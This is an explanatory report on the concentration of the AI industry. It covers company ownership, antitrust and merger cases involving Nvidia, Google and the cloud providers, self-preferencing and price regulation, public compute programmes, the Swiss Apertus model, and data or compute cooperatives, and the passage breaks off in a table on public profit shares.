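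The largest gains went to those who invested in Anthropic or worked there earlier, including the seven co-founders and many employees. Amazon held 14.6 per cent of the company at the listing and Google 13.4 per cent. Lichtenberg calculates that their shares were worth about $308 billion at the offer price, and that they had invested roughly $51 billion. (The $1.5 trillion valuation appears to include shares that Anthropic has promised to staff and lenders but not yet issued, so 14.6 per cent of the existing shares is worth less than 14.6 per cent of that total.) Amazon would own 23.6 per cent if it could convert all its notes.

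Owning Anthropic's shares does not bring control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company run by the co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and no right to profits. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares but still have influence as suppliers of computing.

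OpenAI's ownership is divided differently. After it reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, a charitable foundation about 26 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. New investors have since reduced these shares. Some of any future profit should go to charity through the foundation's stake, but the value of that stake depends on the same expectations as the other owners' stakes.

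Anyone with a pension or an index fund that holds Amazon or Alphabet indirectly owns a little of Anthropic. But according to Federal Reserve data on household wealth, the richest 1 per cent of American households own about half of all the shares and mutual funds that households hold, and the poorer half own about 1 per cent. If AI adds $1 trillion to the value of these holdings and the gain follows the same pattern, households in the top 1 per cent would gain about $370,000 each on average, and those in the bottom half about $150. These figures leave out shares in workplace pensions, which more people have, so they somewhat exaggerate the gap.

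Foreigners own nearly a fifth of American shares, according to surveys by the US Treasury, and each country's holdings depend mostly on how much it has saved. Norway has invested its oil money in shares around the world through a state fund, which owns a little over 1 per cent of Nvidia. One per cent of Nvidia's latest quarterly profit comes to about $117 for each Norwegian. Nigeria also exports oil and has about 40 times as many people, but it has no fund of comparable size, so Nigerians who pay for AI receive very little of the profits.

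## Opening private systems by law

Many critics of concentration accept that scale may make AI cheaper. They want the law to make the largest companies deal fairly with everyone else, not to break them up. A competition authority can stop a company from buying a supplier its rivals depend on. Courts can make it share data, and legislators can make it easier for customers to leave. A regulator can go further and set the company's prices and terms of sale. Governments have tried all of these measures, though mostly on search engines, cloud services and telephone networks rather than on AI models.

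### Mergers and partnerships

Merger review is meant to prevent foreclosure. The authority asks whether a purchase would give the buyer control of something its competitors need, and whether the buyer would profit from withholding it. It can then block the deal or attach conditions.

The partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers have mostly escaped this test. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about these deals. Its staff published their findings a year later and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The cloud companies had stakes in the developers and a share of their revenue, and some also had exclusive rights or a right to be consulted. The developers had promised to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The staff worried that this could make it harder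 for other developers to get chips and engineers, and harder for the partners to leave, and that a cloud company could learn the technical secrets of a developer it competes with.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at several of the same partnerships in 2024 and 2025. It decided it could not investigate Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic or Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and it cleared Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff. Merger law covers deals that give one company control or influence over another, but a developer can depend heavily on a supplier that has neither. Anthropic's promise to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon probably ties it to Amazon more closely than Amazon's non-voting shares do.

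### Nvidia and Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion, including about $1 billion to retain staff. Over 18 million developers use the site, which hosts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to the Taiwanese news report *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026).

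The US Justice Department is asking whether acquiring Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of an important channel for distributing AI. *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese report by 鲍, adds that officials are also looking at Nvidia's purchases of two software companies, SchedMD and Run:ai, and its licensing deal with the chip start-up Groq. They want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq's processors. The wider investigation began under President Biden. By late October the department had not publicly issued a "second request", the demand for documents that opens an in-depth merger review.

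Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will keep working with other chipmakers and cloud companies. Nvidia has good reason to keep open-weight models popular, since people who run them need chips, but less reason to help them run well on chips from AMD or Google. It could keep its promise and still add new features for its own chips first, or make its chips the default when a user clicks to run a model. Ten civil society groups quoted by Bologa (2026) in *AI Antitrust* warned European authorities that Europe could escape dependence on a few models but become dependent on one company's chips. A condition attached to the merger would be easier to enforce than a promise, but an authority would still have to notice when a competitor's chip got worse support.

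European law may not cover Nvidia's deal for Hugging Face. Bologa reports that Hugging Face's revenue is only about $150 million a year, while the EU normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have EU sales above €250 million. Nvidia is paying 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, so sales are a poor measure of what it is buying. Germany and Austria also have a test based on a deal's price. The European Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai even though it was below the EU threshold. Nvidia challenged that review, and a ruling is due in December 2026.

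### The order to share Google's search data

A court can also open a system after its owner has broken the law. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly with exclusive deals to be the default search engine. He later refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for defaults. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) contains the final terms of the remedy.

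Google must give qualified competitors some information from its index of web pages and some records of users' searches and clicks. It must also sell them search results and text advertisements, so they can serve users while they build better products of their own. Makers of AI chatbots can qualify, because Mehta thought chatbots had begun to do some of what search engines do and did not want Google to extend its dominance to AI.

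Much of the opinion concerns details that could make the remedy useless. The Justice Department first wanted Google to sell its results at marginal cost, but Mehta refused because such a low price would discourage anyone else from supplying search results. Google must instead offer competitors terms no worse than its other customers get. Mehta sided with the government in rejecting Google's usual rules on how customers display the results, which would have stopped a chatbot from working them into an answer. He agreed with Google that competitors should have to renew their certification each year, and he barred them from selling the data unless an expert committee or the court agrees.

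The work has gone slowly. The first three members of that expert committee started in earnest on 30 March 2026, after two months of negotiation over their contracts. They asked Google to name someone they could interview about data security, and a month later it had not done so, according to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026). The department expected the first competitors to get access in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 "at the earliest". Before Google can share any user data, the government has to choose privacy safeguards, which Google then has six months to apply. In August, the department told the court that the two sides were still discussing legal protection for the committee's staff (US Department of Justice, 2026).

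That is roughly the pace the court expected, since it set a six-year term and allowed one year for setup. The appeals are a bigger threat. In May, Mehta refused to pause the data sharing because it was still months away, but the sharing cannot start until Google has had 45 days' notice and a chance to ask again for a pause, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). In October, Google told Mehta that the enforcers' proposals went further than his order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December.

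Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole verdict, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The states suing Google want a ban on its payments for defaults because otherwise, they argue, it will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Allcott and colleagues' experiment supports the states on the most important point, since it predicted that sharing data would hardly change Google's share while defaults had a large effect.

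Tech Policy Press's *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* replies that the remedies should not be judged by Google's share, because new wholesalers could sell search results to many smaller companies, which could then compete even if Google stayed the largest. This is plausible for chatbots, which Allcott and colleagues did not study. Chatbots need fresh results to answer questions about today's news and may not want to buy them from a competitor.

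A second case against Google, over its advertising technology, ended in a similar way. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema ordered Google to integrate its products closely with its rivals' but refused to make it sell any of its own. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) complains that two judges found Google guilty and let it keep the tools it used to break the law. Vaheesan's employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. A sale would remove Google's reason to favour its own products, whereas an order to cooperate needs years of supervision.

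### Leaving a cloud company

The EU's Data Act also tries to make it easier to switch cloud providers. Since September 2025 customers have been able to leave with no more than two months' notice, and the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move. From January 2027 providers may not charge for moving the data out.

The fee for moving data may not be the main obstacle to switching clouds. Suppose a company rents cloud services for $100,000 a month, stores a million gigabytes, and would pay 5 cents per gigabyte to move them. A competitor that is 5 per cent cheaper would save it $5,000 a month, so it would take ten months to recover the $50,000 fee. If its engineers also have to spend $300,000 rewriting software that works only on the old cloud, recovering that would take another five years. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had already dropped the fee in early 2024 for customers who left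 altogether. The Data Act addresses the cost of rewriting software with rules on open interfaces, but these are much harder to enforce than a ban on a fee. The Act also doesn't cancel commitments to spend a fixed sum, which are what tie the large AI developers to their suppliers.

Gahntz argues that easier cloud switching is one of the few policies that would help in nearly all of his four scenarios for the future AI market. Regulators can write a rule aimed at compute without guessing which models will win.

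The EU's Digital Markets Act instead puts standing duties on "gatekeepers", companies so large that other businesses can hardly avoid them, without anyone first having to prove that they broke the law. Gatekeepers may not unfairly rank their own products above others, and those that run search engines must share search data with competitors on fair terms. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings on how Google should share this data and whether chatbot makers are entitled to it. The Act also covers cloud computing, but the Commission named no cloud service as a gatekeeper in its first rounds. It opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses in November 2025.

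Britain has given the CMA similar powers over companies it finds to have "strategic market status". In July 2025 an inquiry concluded that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on basic cloud infrastructure and recommended using those powers on them. The CMA gave Google strategic market status in search in October 2025. Three months later it proposed letting publishers keep their articles out of Google's AI summaries without disappearing from its search results, which news sites cannot do now.

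### When a supplier gains by treating customers badly

Large companies do not always profit from disadvantaging the businesses that depend on them, because those businesses are also customers. Gatekeeper rules assume that they often do. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models whether a developer would disadvantage these businesses when it sells both access to its model and its own product built on that model. The developer can favour its product without changing the price of access, by giving other companies slower answers, lower limits or fewer features.

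Suppose the developer's model powers a rival programming tool with 100,000 customers. The developer earns $5 a month from each of them through the model, and $12 a month from each customer of its own tool. If it slows the model down for the rival and 20,000 of the rival's customers leave, it loses $100,000 a month in sales of access. If half of them move to its own tool, it gains $120,000 there, for a net gain of $20,000. If only 30 per cent do, it gains $72,000, for a net loss of $28,000. The rival may also notice and take its whole business to another developer, which would cost the first developer a further $400,000 a month. If the chance of that is more than one in twenty, the slowdown loses money on average even when half the departing customers switch to the developer's tool.

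Besanson's model has the same parts. The developer serves itself better than its customers when

α × m × s_U × (1 − s_U + s) > p × ρ × η / q

The left side is the developer's gain in its own market. It rises with α, the share of a product's quality that comes from the model, and with m, the developer's margin on its own product. The developer's product has market share s_U and each rival's has share s. The right side is the access revenue the developer puts at risk, which depends on the access price p, the probability ρ that a rival stays, how strongly that probability responds to quality (η), and the quality q that rivals receive. Favouritism is therefore profitable when the developer's margin on its own product is high, the access price is low and rivals are slow to leave.

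A gap in quality does not prove that the developer has harmed anyone, though. The (1 − s_U) term is its gain from improving its own service, and only the s term comes from making a rival's worse. If the developer's product has 40 per cent of the market and each rival has 5 per cent, the first term is twelve times the second, so the developer might comply with a strict equal-treatment rule by making its own product worse. Besanson also concludes that a regulator should tolerate some difference.

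Besanson estimates that the incentive is strongest for Google, with a predicted gap of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by OpenAI at 0.20. These figures deserve little weight, because with the values the paper gives for Google, including 20 rivals, the left side of the formula cannot exceed about 0.08. The paper's estimate that discrimination costs $35 billion to $95 billion a year depends largely on an assumed loss of $8 to $25 per user. The trade-off does not depend on either estimate.

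The model includes only one developer, and competition weakens the incentive. Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, added Claude to its Copilot office assistant, and Besanson attributes this to pressure from competitors and regulators. But a developer can also be generous until customers have built their products around its AI model, then let the service decline, though not enough to make them leave. In Bologa's article, Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, similarly warns that a dominant cloud company could favour its own AI through prices, computing power or technical links.

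Besanson proposes that large integrated developers give similar customers the same speed, reliability and limits as their own products. An auditor would check this by sending the same request through the developer's product and its paid access at the same time. The comparison is messy because a developer's product adds its own instructions, stored results and tools. In early 2026 programmers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected Anthropic of moving computing power to newer models, which it denied. A chip shortage or a change in what people asked for would have looked the same from outside.

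### Setting the price

Equal terms may still leave customers with a bad price. Suppose a developer charges everyone, including its own programming tool, $20 a month per user for access that costs it $5, and sells the tool for $20. The access charge takes all of the tool's revenue, but the company still keeps $15 per user before other costs. A rival that pays $20 for access and has any other costs must charge more than $20 to break even. A regulator would have to check that the developer's retail price covers the access price and the tool's other costs, or set the access price itself.

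American regulators have long set electricity prices by rate of return. They allow the company a yearly revenue of

R = O + D + r × B

where O is its running costs, D is the yearly wear on its equipment, B is the value of that equipment and r is the return its investors need. A company with running costs of $6 billion and $10 billion of new equipment that lasts five years has D of $2 billion. At a return of 10 per cent it may collect $9 billion. If it sells 3 billion units, the price is $3.

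This keeps profits down but gives the company little reason to save money. If it cuts its running costs by $1 billion, the regulator lowers its revenue to $8 billion at the next review, so the company keeps the saving only until then. It may also buy too much equipment. If the regulator allows a 12 per cent return when investors would accept 10, every extra billion dollars of equipment adds $20 million a year to profit, whether or not anyone needs it. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this incentive to overinvest in 1962.

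Britain tried to fix the first problem when it privatised its telephone company in 1984. It capped the company's prices several years ahead and let it keep whatever it saved in the meantime. This works only if the regulator can predict how fast costs will fall. A cap on the price of AI that started at a cost of $1 and fell by 10 per cent a year would have stood at 84 cents after the 20 months that Korinek and Vipra studied, when the cost was 8 cents. A cap set to fall to 8 cents would have bankrupted the developer if costs had only halved.

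The regulator would also have to decide which costs to count. In Amodei's example, the developer's allowed revenue would be $2 billion plus a return if the regulator counted only the current model, and $12 billion if it also counted training the next one. The regulator would have to define the product too, because a developer held to a price per token can give longer answers or quietly serve a smaller model. Reviews of electricity prices often take most of a year, longer than a frontier model usually keeps its lead. Regulating one price is also not enough, since Athey and Scott Morton showed that a monopolist can use an access fee to recover most of what it loses to a cap on usage fees.

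Price control suits slow-changing things such as power lines, and perhaps data centres, much better than it suits models. Even in data centres, holding rents below the market price while chips are scarce would mean that more customers wanted chips than could have them, and somebody would have to choose among them.

### Investment, delay and who benefits

Companies invest less if they expect to have to share the result at a low price. Revenue from successful models also has to cover the cost of failed ones. If training costs $10 billion and half of all models fail, a regulator that sets prices would have to let each success recover $20 billion, which voters would probably see as an outrageous profit. Duties of equal treatment avoid most of this difficulty because they leave the price to the developer. They can still weaken the incentive to invest, because a developer may build a good model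 partly for the advantage it gives the company's own products.

The law is also slow. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, and competitors will have waited more than six years for the data. Mehta let chatbot makers benefit from the remedy, which shows that a judge can update a case while it is under way. Rules written in advance avoid a long trial but can miss new products. The Digital Markets Act, which the EU adopted two months before ChatGPT appeared, covers search engines, virtual assistants and cloud services but has no category for foundation models. *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026), from KGI, an institute at Georgetown University, stresses that a remedy like Google's needs technical experts and years of monitoring. An authority has to hire those experts away from the companies it supervises.

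New rules may also favor large firms, which can comply more easily. Gatekeeper duties largely avoid this problem because they apply only to the largest firms, while the Data Act's switching rules also bind small European cloud companies. The Google order puts much of the burden on Google, which has to pay for the expert committee. But a small search engine that wants the data has to pass security audits and show every year that it still plans to compete. Mehta named Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI as companies that would have no trouble meeting these requirements. Microsoft and OpenAI hardly need help, so the remedy could move some of Google's advantage to other large firms.

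Forced sharing can also be dangerous. Search records reveal illnesses, debts and affairs even with the names removed, so competitors that receive the records have to accept audits and may not sell them. If a court ordered a developer to share the weights of a dangerous model, nobody could take them back. Access through the developer's servers is safer, since the developer can watch for misuse and cut people off.

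The remaining case is a model that a developer wants to keep from general release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, to about a dozen partners. Such a restriction could protect the public or the developer's own products, and, as with the request for an antitrust exemption, an official cannot tell which from the decision alone. Besanson would presume it legitimate if the developer publishes its reasons, admits everyone with a comparable need, including competitors, and says what would have to happen before a wider release. In Besanson's view Anthropic met these conditions, and its partners included Google and Microsoft. The second condition is the most useful, because a developer that lets in its strongest rivals gives up most of the commercial advantage of shutting others out. It offers much less protection to a start-up too small to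 be invited.

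## Public compute, public models and cooperative ownership

Access rules are meant to make the largest AI companies treat others fairly, but they leave those companies in charge of their systems. Some critics would rather change who owns the systems. Governments could buy computers for researchers and start-ups, train models and give them away, or take shares in AI companies. People who supply data or own chips could form cooperatives.

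### The case for a public option

Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so a price well above the running cost wastes value by turning away people whom the developer could serve cheaply. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) calls language models quasi-public goods, because many people can use the same model at once but its owner can shut out those who don't pay. In its theory, a developer restricts access until the extra profit equals what it loses in users, technology and reputation. The developer has no reason to count the benefits to others, such as a discovery that a biologist makes with an open model, so it restricts access more than is best for society.

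Zhang and Zhang also score models for "publicness" on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's score fell from 0.86 for GPT-2 in 2019 to 0.37 for GPT-4 in 2023. The index gives equal weight to spare capacity, openness and net benefits to others, so heavy use lowers a model's score, which is partly why ChatGPT ranks last of five. The decline is clear even without the index, since OpenAI published GPT-2's weights but not GPT-4's.

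The argument for giving away a model's weights is stronger than the argument for letting people run the model for free. Any number of people can hold a copy of the weights, but answering their questions takes scarce chips and electricity. Even in the earlier example with one developer, total surplus was only slightly higher when taxes paid for training than under a regulated price.

A public model could also cap private prices, as open-weight models can. In that example, if a government sold one at 2 and users valued it at 4 less than the private model, the monopolist's price would fall from 7 to 6 and consumer surplus would rise from 12.5 to 18. If users valued it at 5 less, it would have no effect. A public model also would not lower prices if a company already gave away a better one, so today it would have to beat Kimi K3.1 Pro. It would become more useful if companies stopped publishing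 their weights.

Advocates of public models want them to serve uses that have no paying customer. Romansh, one of Switzerland's four national languages, has only about 60,000 speakers, too few to interest a company that chooses projects by expected sales. Advocates also care about who is accountable for a model's behaviour, because voters can replace the government that funds a public laboratory, whereas a company's managers answer to its shareholders.

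### Computers for researchers and start-ups

Most governments have begun with hardware.

| Programme | Computing power | Public money | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), pilot | Time on existing supercomputers, plus donated cloud services | Up to $35 million over five years for an operations centre | More than 400 research teams by autumn 2025 |
| EU AI factories | 19 sites; the largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips | About €10 billion for 2021–2027, including other supercomputers | Researchers, start-ups and small companies |
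| EU AI gigafactories (planned) | Up to five sites with about 100,000 chips each | A €20 billion fund, alongside private investment | Companies and researchers |
| CalCompute, California | A plan, due by 1 January 2027 | None in the law that created it | None yet |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 rented chips in early 2026, with 20,000 more announced | About $1.2 billion over five years for the whole mission | Start-ups, universities and public bodies |

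OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. That was about 70 times the compute of JUPITER, Europe's largest public machine, whose chips are roughly as powerful as H100s. India's chips are of several types, but even if each matched an H100, OpenAI would have had about 45 times as much compute. A gigafactory with 100,000 of the newest chips would equal perhaps 250,000 H100s, so five of them would have less compute than OpenAI had in 2025. The EU's competition for gigafactory sites was delayed into 2026.

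The American programme is the smallest relative to the size of its country's economy. A government task force asked in 2023 for $2.6 billion over six years. The operations centre's $35 million would have paid for about eight hours of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia gave the pilot $30 million worth of computing and software, and Microsoft gave it $20 million in cloud credits, so American researchers who want to be independent of the largest companies rely partly on gifts from them. CalCompute, a public computing cluster that California provided for in the law that makes large developers publish their safety protocols, is still a proposal.

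Instead of building its own data centres, India invites private cloud companies to offer chips at a set price and pays up to 40 per cent of the bill for approved users, who pay about 65 rupees (75 cents) an hour on average. The scheme was quick. Sarvam, an Indian start-up, got 4,096 H100 chips through it and released an open-weight model with 105 billion parameters in early 2026. But the state owns nothing when the subsidy ends. While chips are scarce, the subsidy also mostly moves capacity from one group of Indian users to another, unless the promise of steady demand persuades cloud companies to import more chips.

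All these programmes can help university researchers who lack chips. A team studying why models invent facts may need a few dozen chips for a month, and Princeton's 300 H100s have to serve the whole university. The programmes do little for anyone who wants to compete with OpenAI, and only the gigafactories are meant to help with that.

### Apertus, a public model

Switzerland went further and trained a model, Apertus. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the larger version was trained on 15 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Alps, a public supercomputer. The run took about 6 million chip-hours, 6.74 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

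The Apertus project has not published its full cost. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss academy of engineering (SATW), reports that the electricity alone cost more than a million Swiss francs. Renting the same chips at $2 to $3 an hour would have cost $12 million to $18 million. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* says the wider research programme behind Apertus began with more than 10 million chip-hours and also received 20 million francs.

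Six million GPU hours is a lot for a university but very little for a large developer. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied that in about three and a half hours. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which came out two months before Apertus. That is 74 times as many as Apertus used. JUPITER could repeat the Apertus run in ten days, but a run the size of Grok 4's would take it about two years, even if it did nothing else.

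Apertus is far more open than most open-weight models. The team published the training data, code and intermediate versions as well as the final weights, under a licence that allows commercial use. It left out web pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including copies made before the owners opted out. It also skipped some tokens when scoring the model's predictions during training, which makes it harder for a model to memorise passages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested whether Apertus would continue 10,672 passages from old books word for word. It reproduced most of the text in only 22 cases, all from much-copied works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. This matters for the copyright dispute because it shows that a developer can prevent most copying and still train a model.

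The performance was weaker. The table gives scores out of 100 for the instruction-following version of Apertus and two open-weight models of similar size.

| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.6 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
| Short programming tasks (MBPP) | 47.0 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
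| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| Common sense in 31 languages | 55.3 | 53.8 | 51.5 |

When the Swiss model Apertus appeared, Llama 3.3 was nine months old and Qwen2.5 was a year old, yet both outperformed it on knowledge of Switzerland. On a four-option multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, Apertus got 30.6 per cent right, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus, put it about two years behind the best American models at launch, according to Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. heise online's *Apertus tested* also found the larger version clearly weaker than the leading models of the day.

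Compute explains only part of the gap, since Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 were similar in size to Apertus and trained on about as much text or slightly more. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the other models, unlike Apertus, had gone through reinforcement learning, which improves maths and programming. Apertus also lost some training material by respecting opt-outs. Leslie Teo, whose team at AI Singapore adapted Apertus, told Swissinfo that a fully open developer has to give up some data and that the model is less capable as a result.

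Apertus did best at the work that companies neglect. It translated between German and all six written forms of Romansh better than Llama 3.3. Its training text covered more than 1,800 languages, and about 40 per cent of it was in languages other than English.

### A year of Apertus

The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. They kept training the old models, the larger on 2 trillion more tokens and the smaller on 4 trillion more (Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*). The new version accepts images and audio, can reason before it answers, and reads four times as much text at once. It is still the current version (Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*), and Swissinfo reports that version 2.0 is due in 2027.

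Users of Apertus think it has improved but still trails other models. Artificialy often prefers it for translation, especially of sensitive documents, but finds it behind other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. Liip, a Zurich agency that tried it in a tool for answering residents' questions, told Swissinfo that too many of its answers went beyond the sources it was given. Liip has not used it for a client. By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but the project knew of only about 70 outside organisations that had put it to use. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate official documents without sending them to a company, and the Basel news site Bajour uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts (CSCS (2026)).

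Apertus became less open as the project grew. EU law makes developers publish a summary of their training data, and AIAL, a research group in Dublin that studies AI accountability, grades these summaries. It gave the first Apertus 93 per cent for transparency. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the new version 54 per cent, mainly because the summary mentions web crawlers but doesn't explain how the team used them. The missing documentation is easy to add, but openness takes staff time with every release, and a team under pressure to catch up will be tempted to spend less time on it.

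The computing gap is even wider for serving the public. Public AI, a non-commercial service that offers Apertus to anyone, set aside over 115,000 chip-hours for it, equivalent to about 13 chips running for a year (*With love, from Switzerland*, 2025). Apertus also underlies a chatbot from Current AI, a partnership that funds AI in the public interest. EPFL neither runs that chatbot nor handles its users' data (Petersen, *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*). A Swiss voter who disliked the chatbot's answers could therefore not hold EPFL responsible for them, and the Swiss government is responsible only for the underlying model.

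The Swiss project tried to give its model publicly agreed values by writing a charter of eleven principles. In a survey, 97 per cent of the people who took a side agreed that chatbots should follow them. Principles such as preventing harm are bound to be popular, though, and most arguments are about what they mean in a particular case. For controversial questions, the team had Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, score how well possible answers fitted the charter.

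On this evidence Apertus does not restrain private prices, and its makers do not expect it to. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Switzerland spent perhaps $15 million on computing and got a translation model it can run on its own machines, a training data set that outsiders can inspect, and students who have worked on a large model, which is a good return on a small budget. A government that wanted a rival to Claude or GPT would need to spend a hundred times as much and keep spending.

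*Beyond Monoliths* suggests that a modest model might reach more people through a router, which is software that sends each question to whichever of many models suits it best. A letter in Romansh could go to Apertus and a programming task to Claude. Most of those who wrote the paper work for Martian, a company that builds routers. The owner of a popular router would gain the power to decide which models people use, much as the owner of a search engine decides which websites they find.

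### Cooperatives for data

A data cooperative holds data on behalf of its members and decides with them who may use it and for how much. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, stores members' health records and lets each member choose which research projects may see them, but it does not pay members.

Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, offers the public model Apertus in its assistant, Lumo. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that users can volunteer feedback on the answers, which Proton passes to the Apertus researchers. Newcomers find records of how people use a product harder to buy than any other data, so donated feedback is worth more to a public model than additional web pages. People who donate feedback probably care more about privacy than most users, which may skew what the researchers learn.

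In *Radical Markets* (2018), the lawyer Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl argue that technology companies should pay people for their data. They consider data a kind of labour, because people produce them by searching, writing and labelling photos, and the companies get this work for free. They calculate that if AI grew to a tenth of the economy and companies paid data workers a fair share, a family of four might receive more than $20,000 a year. Because one person has no bargaining power against Google, they propose data unions that could call a strike.

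The formula in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* gives a rough idea of what a data strike could achieve. In it, output is proportional to the quantity of data raised to the power of 0.06. If a union with a tenth of all users withheld its data, output would fall by 0.6 per cent, and a company would pay no more than that to get the data back. If 99 per cent of users withheld theirs, output would fall by 24 per cent, and each member would be worth nearly four times as much to the company as a member of the small union. A data union therefore needs almost everyone to join and stay, but anyone who leaves during a strike can sell their data alone at the higher price the strike has created.

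Payments to each person would be small even without a strike. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Someone who has written a novel's worth of text on the web, about 100,000 tokens, would have supplied one 150-millionth of that. If Anthropic trained on the same amount of text and paid a tenth of its $68 billion annual revenue to the people who wrote it, this person would get about $45 a year. Most people have written less, and working out who wrote what might cost more than the payment.

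Collective action works better for people whose work is scarce or already has a recognised price. Writers who sued Anthropic got about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, usually shared with the publisher, because a class action let them bargain together. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, won a ruling against OpenAI in Munich in November 2025 over its use of song lyrics. Companies also treat data as labour when they pay doctors and lawyers to write and check training examples, often at more than $80 an hour, but only people with knowledge the models lack can get this work.

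Employees may bargain together, but independent sellers who agree on a price can break antitrust law. American songwriters' societies have operated under court orders since 1941 for this reason. A union of ordinary users would probably need an exemption. A strong union could also raise costs for small developers as easily as for large ones.

### Pooling machines

People can also pool computing power over the internet. In an ordinary training run, thousands of chips sit in one building and exchange updates after every step. For a model with 72 billion parameters, that means sending about 144 gigabytes each time, which would take 19 minutes over a fast internet line. Newer methods let each participant train alone for a few dozen steps and then send a compressed summary of the changes, which is less than a hundredth as large and takes only seconds to send.

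Covenant-72B, the largest pooled run reported by March 2026, used this approach. About 20 participants, who did not need permission to join, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet. It did about as well as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The run took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, about a fourteenth of what Apertus used and a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Each participant supplied a server with eight high-end Nvidia chips. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars, so the participants were small professional operators rather than people with home computers.

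Free-riding is the main problem with training a model on chips lent by many participants. The finished model is free to download, so a company gains as much by waiting as by lending its chips. The Covenant-72B project paid participants in a digital currency and checked whether each contribution improved the model, since otherwise people could send in nonsense and collect the reward. The value of the pay then depends on the price of the currency, which speculators set. Governance is also difficult, because someone has to choose the training data and decide when to stop training. If votes are allocated by ownership of the currency, a few wealthy holders can control the project.

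Cooperatives may be more useful for running models than for training them. At Yuan and Long's prices, twenty small hospitals could each pay $200,000 to $650,000 for a shared cluster that runs a large open-weight model cheaply, and their doctors' combined requests would keep the chips busier than one hospital's would. Members pay for what they use, so they are less tempted to free-ride.

American farmers solved a similar problem in the 1930s. Private companies thought it unprofitable to run power lines to remote farms, so farmers formed cooperatives, borrowed from the federal government to build the lines, and bought electricity wholesale. The share of farms with electricity rose from about a tenth in 1935 to about nine-tenths by the early 1950s. The cooperatives owned the local network and mostly left generation to others. An AI cooperative could likewise own the computing cluster and leave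 model training to Moonshot, Meta or a public laboratory, though it would depend on one of them continuing to publish good models.

### A public share of the profits

Governments could leave AI companies in private hands and take a share of their income. The table shows how much a tenth of current profits would pay per person, based on populations of 342 million in the United States and 8.2 billion worldwide.

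| Source of profit | A tenth of a year's profit | Per American | Per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, net income at its latest quarterly pace | $26.1 billion | $76 | $3.20 |
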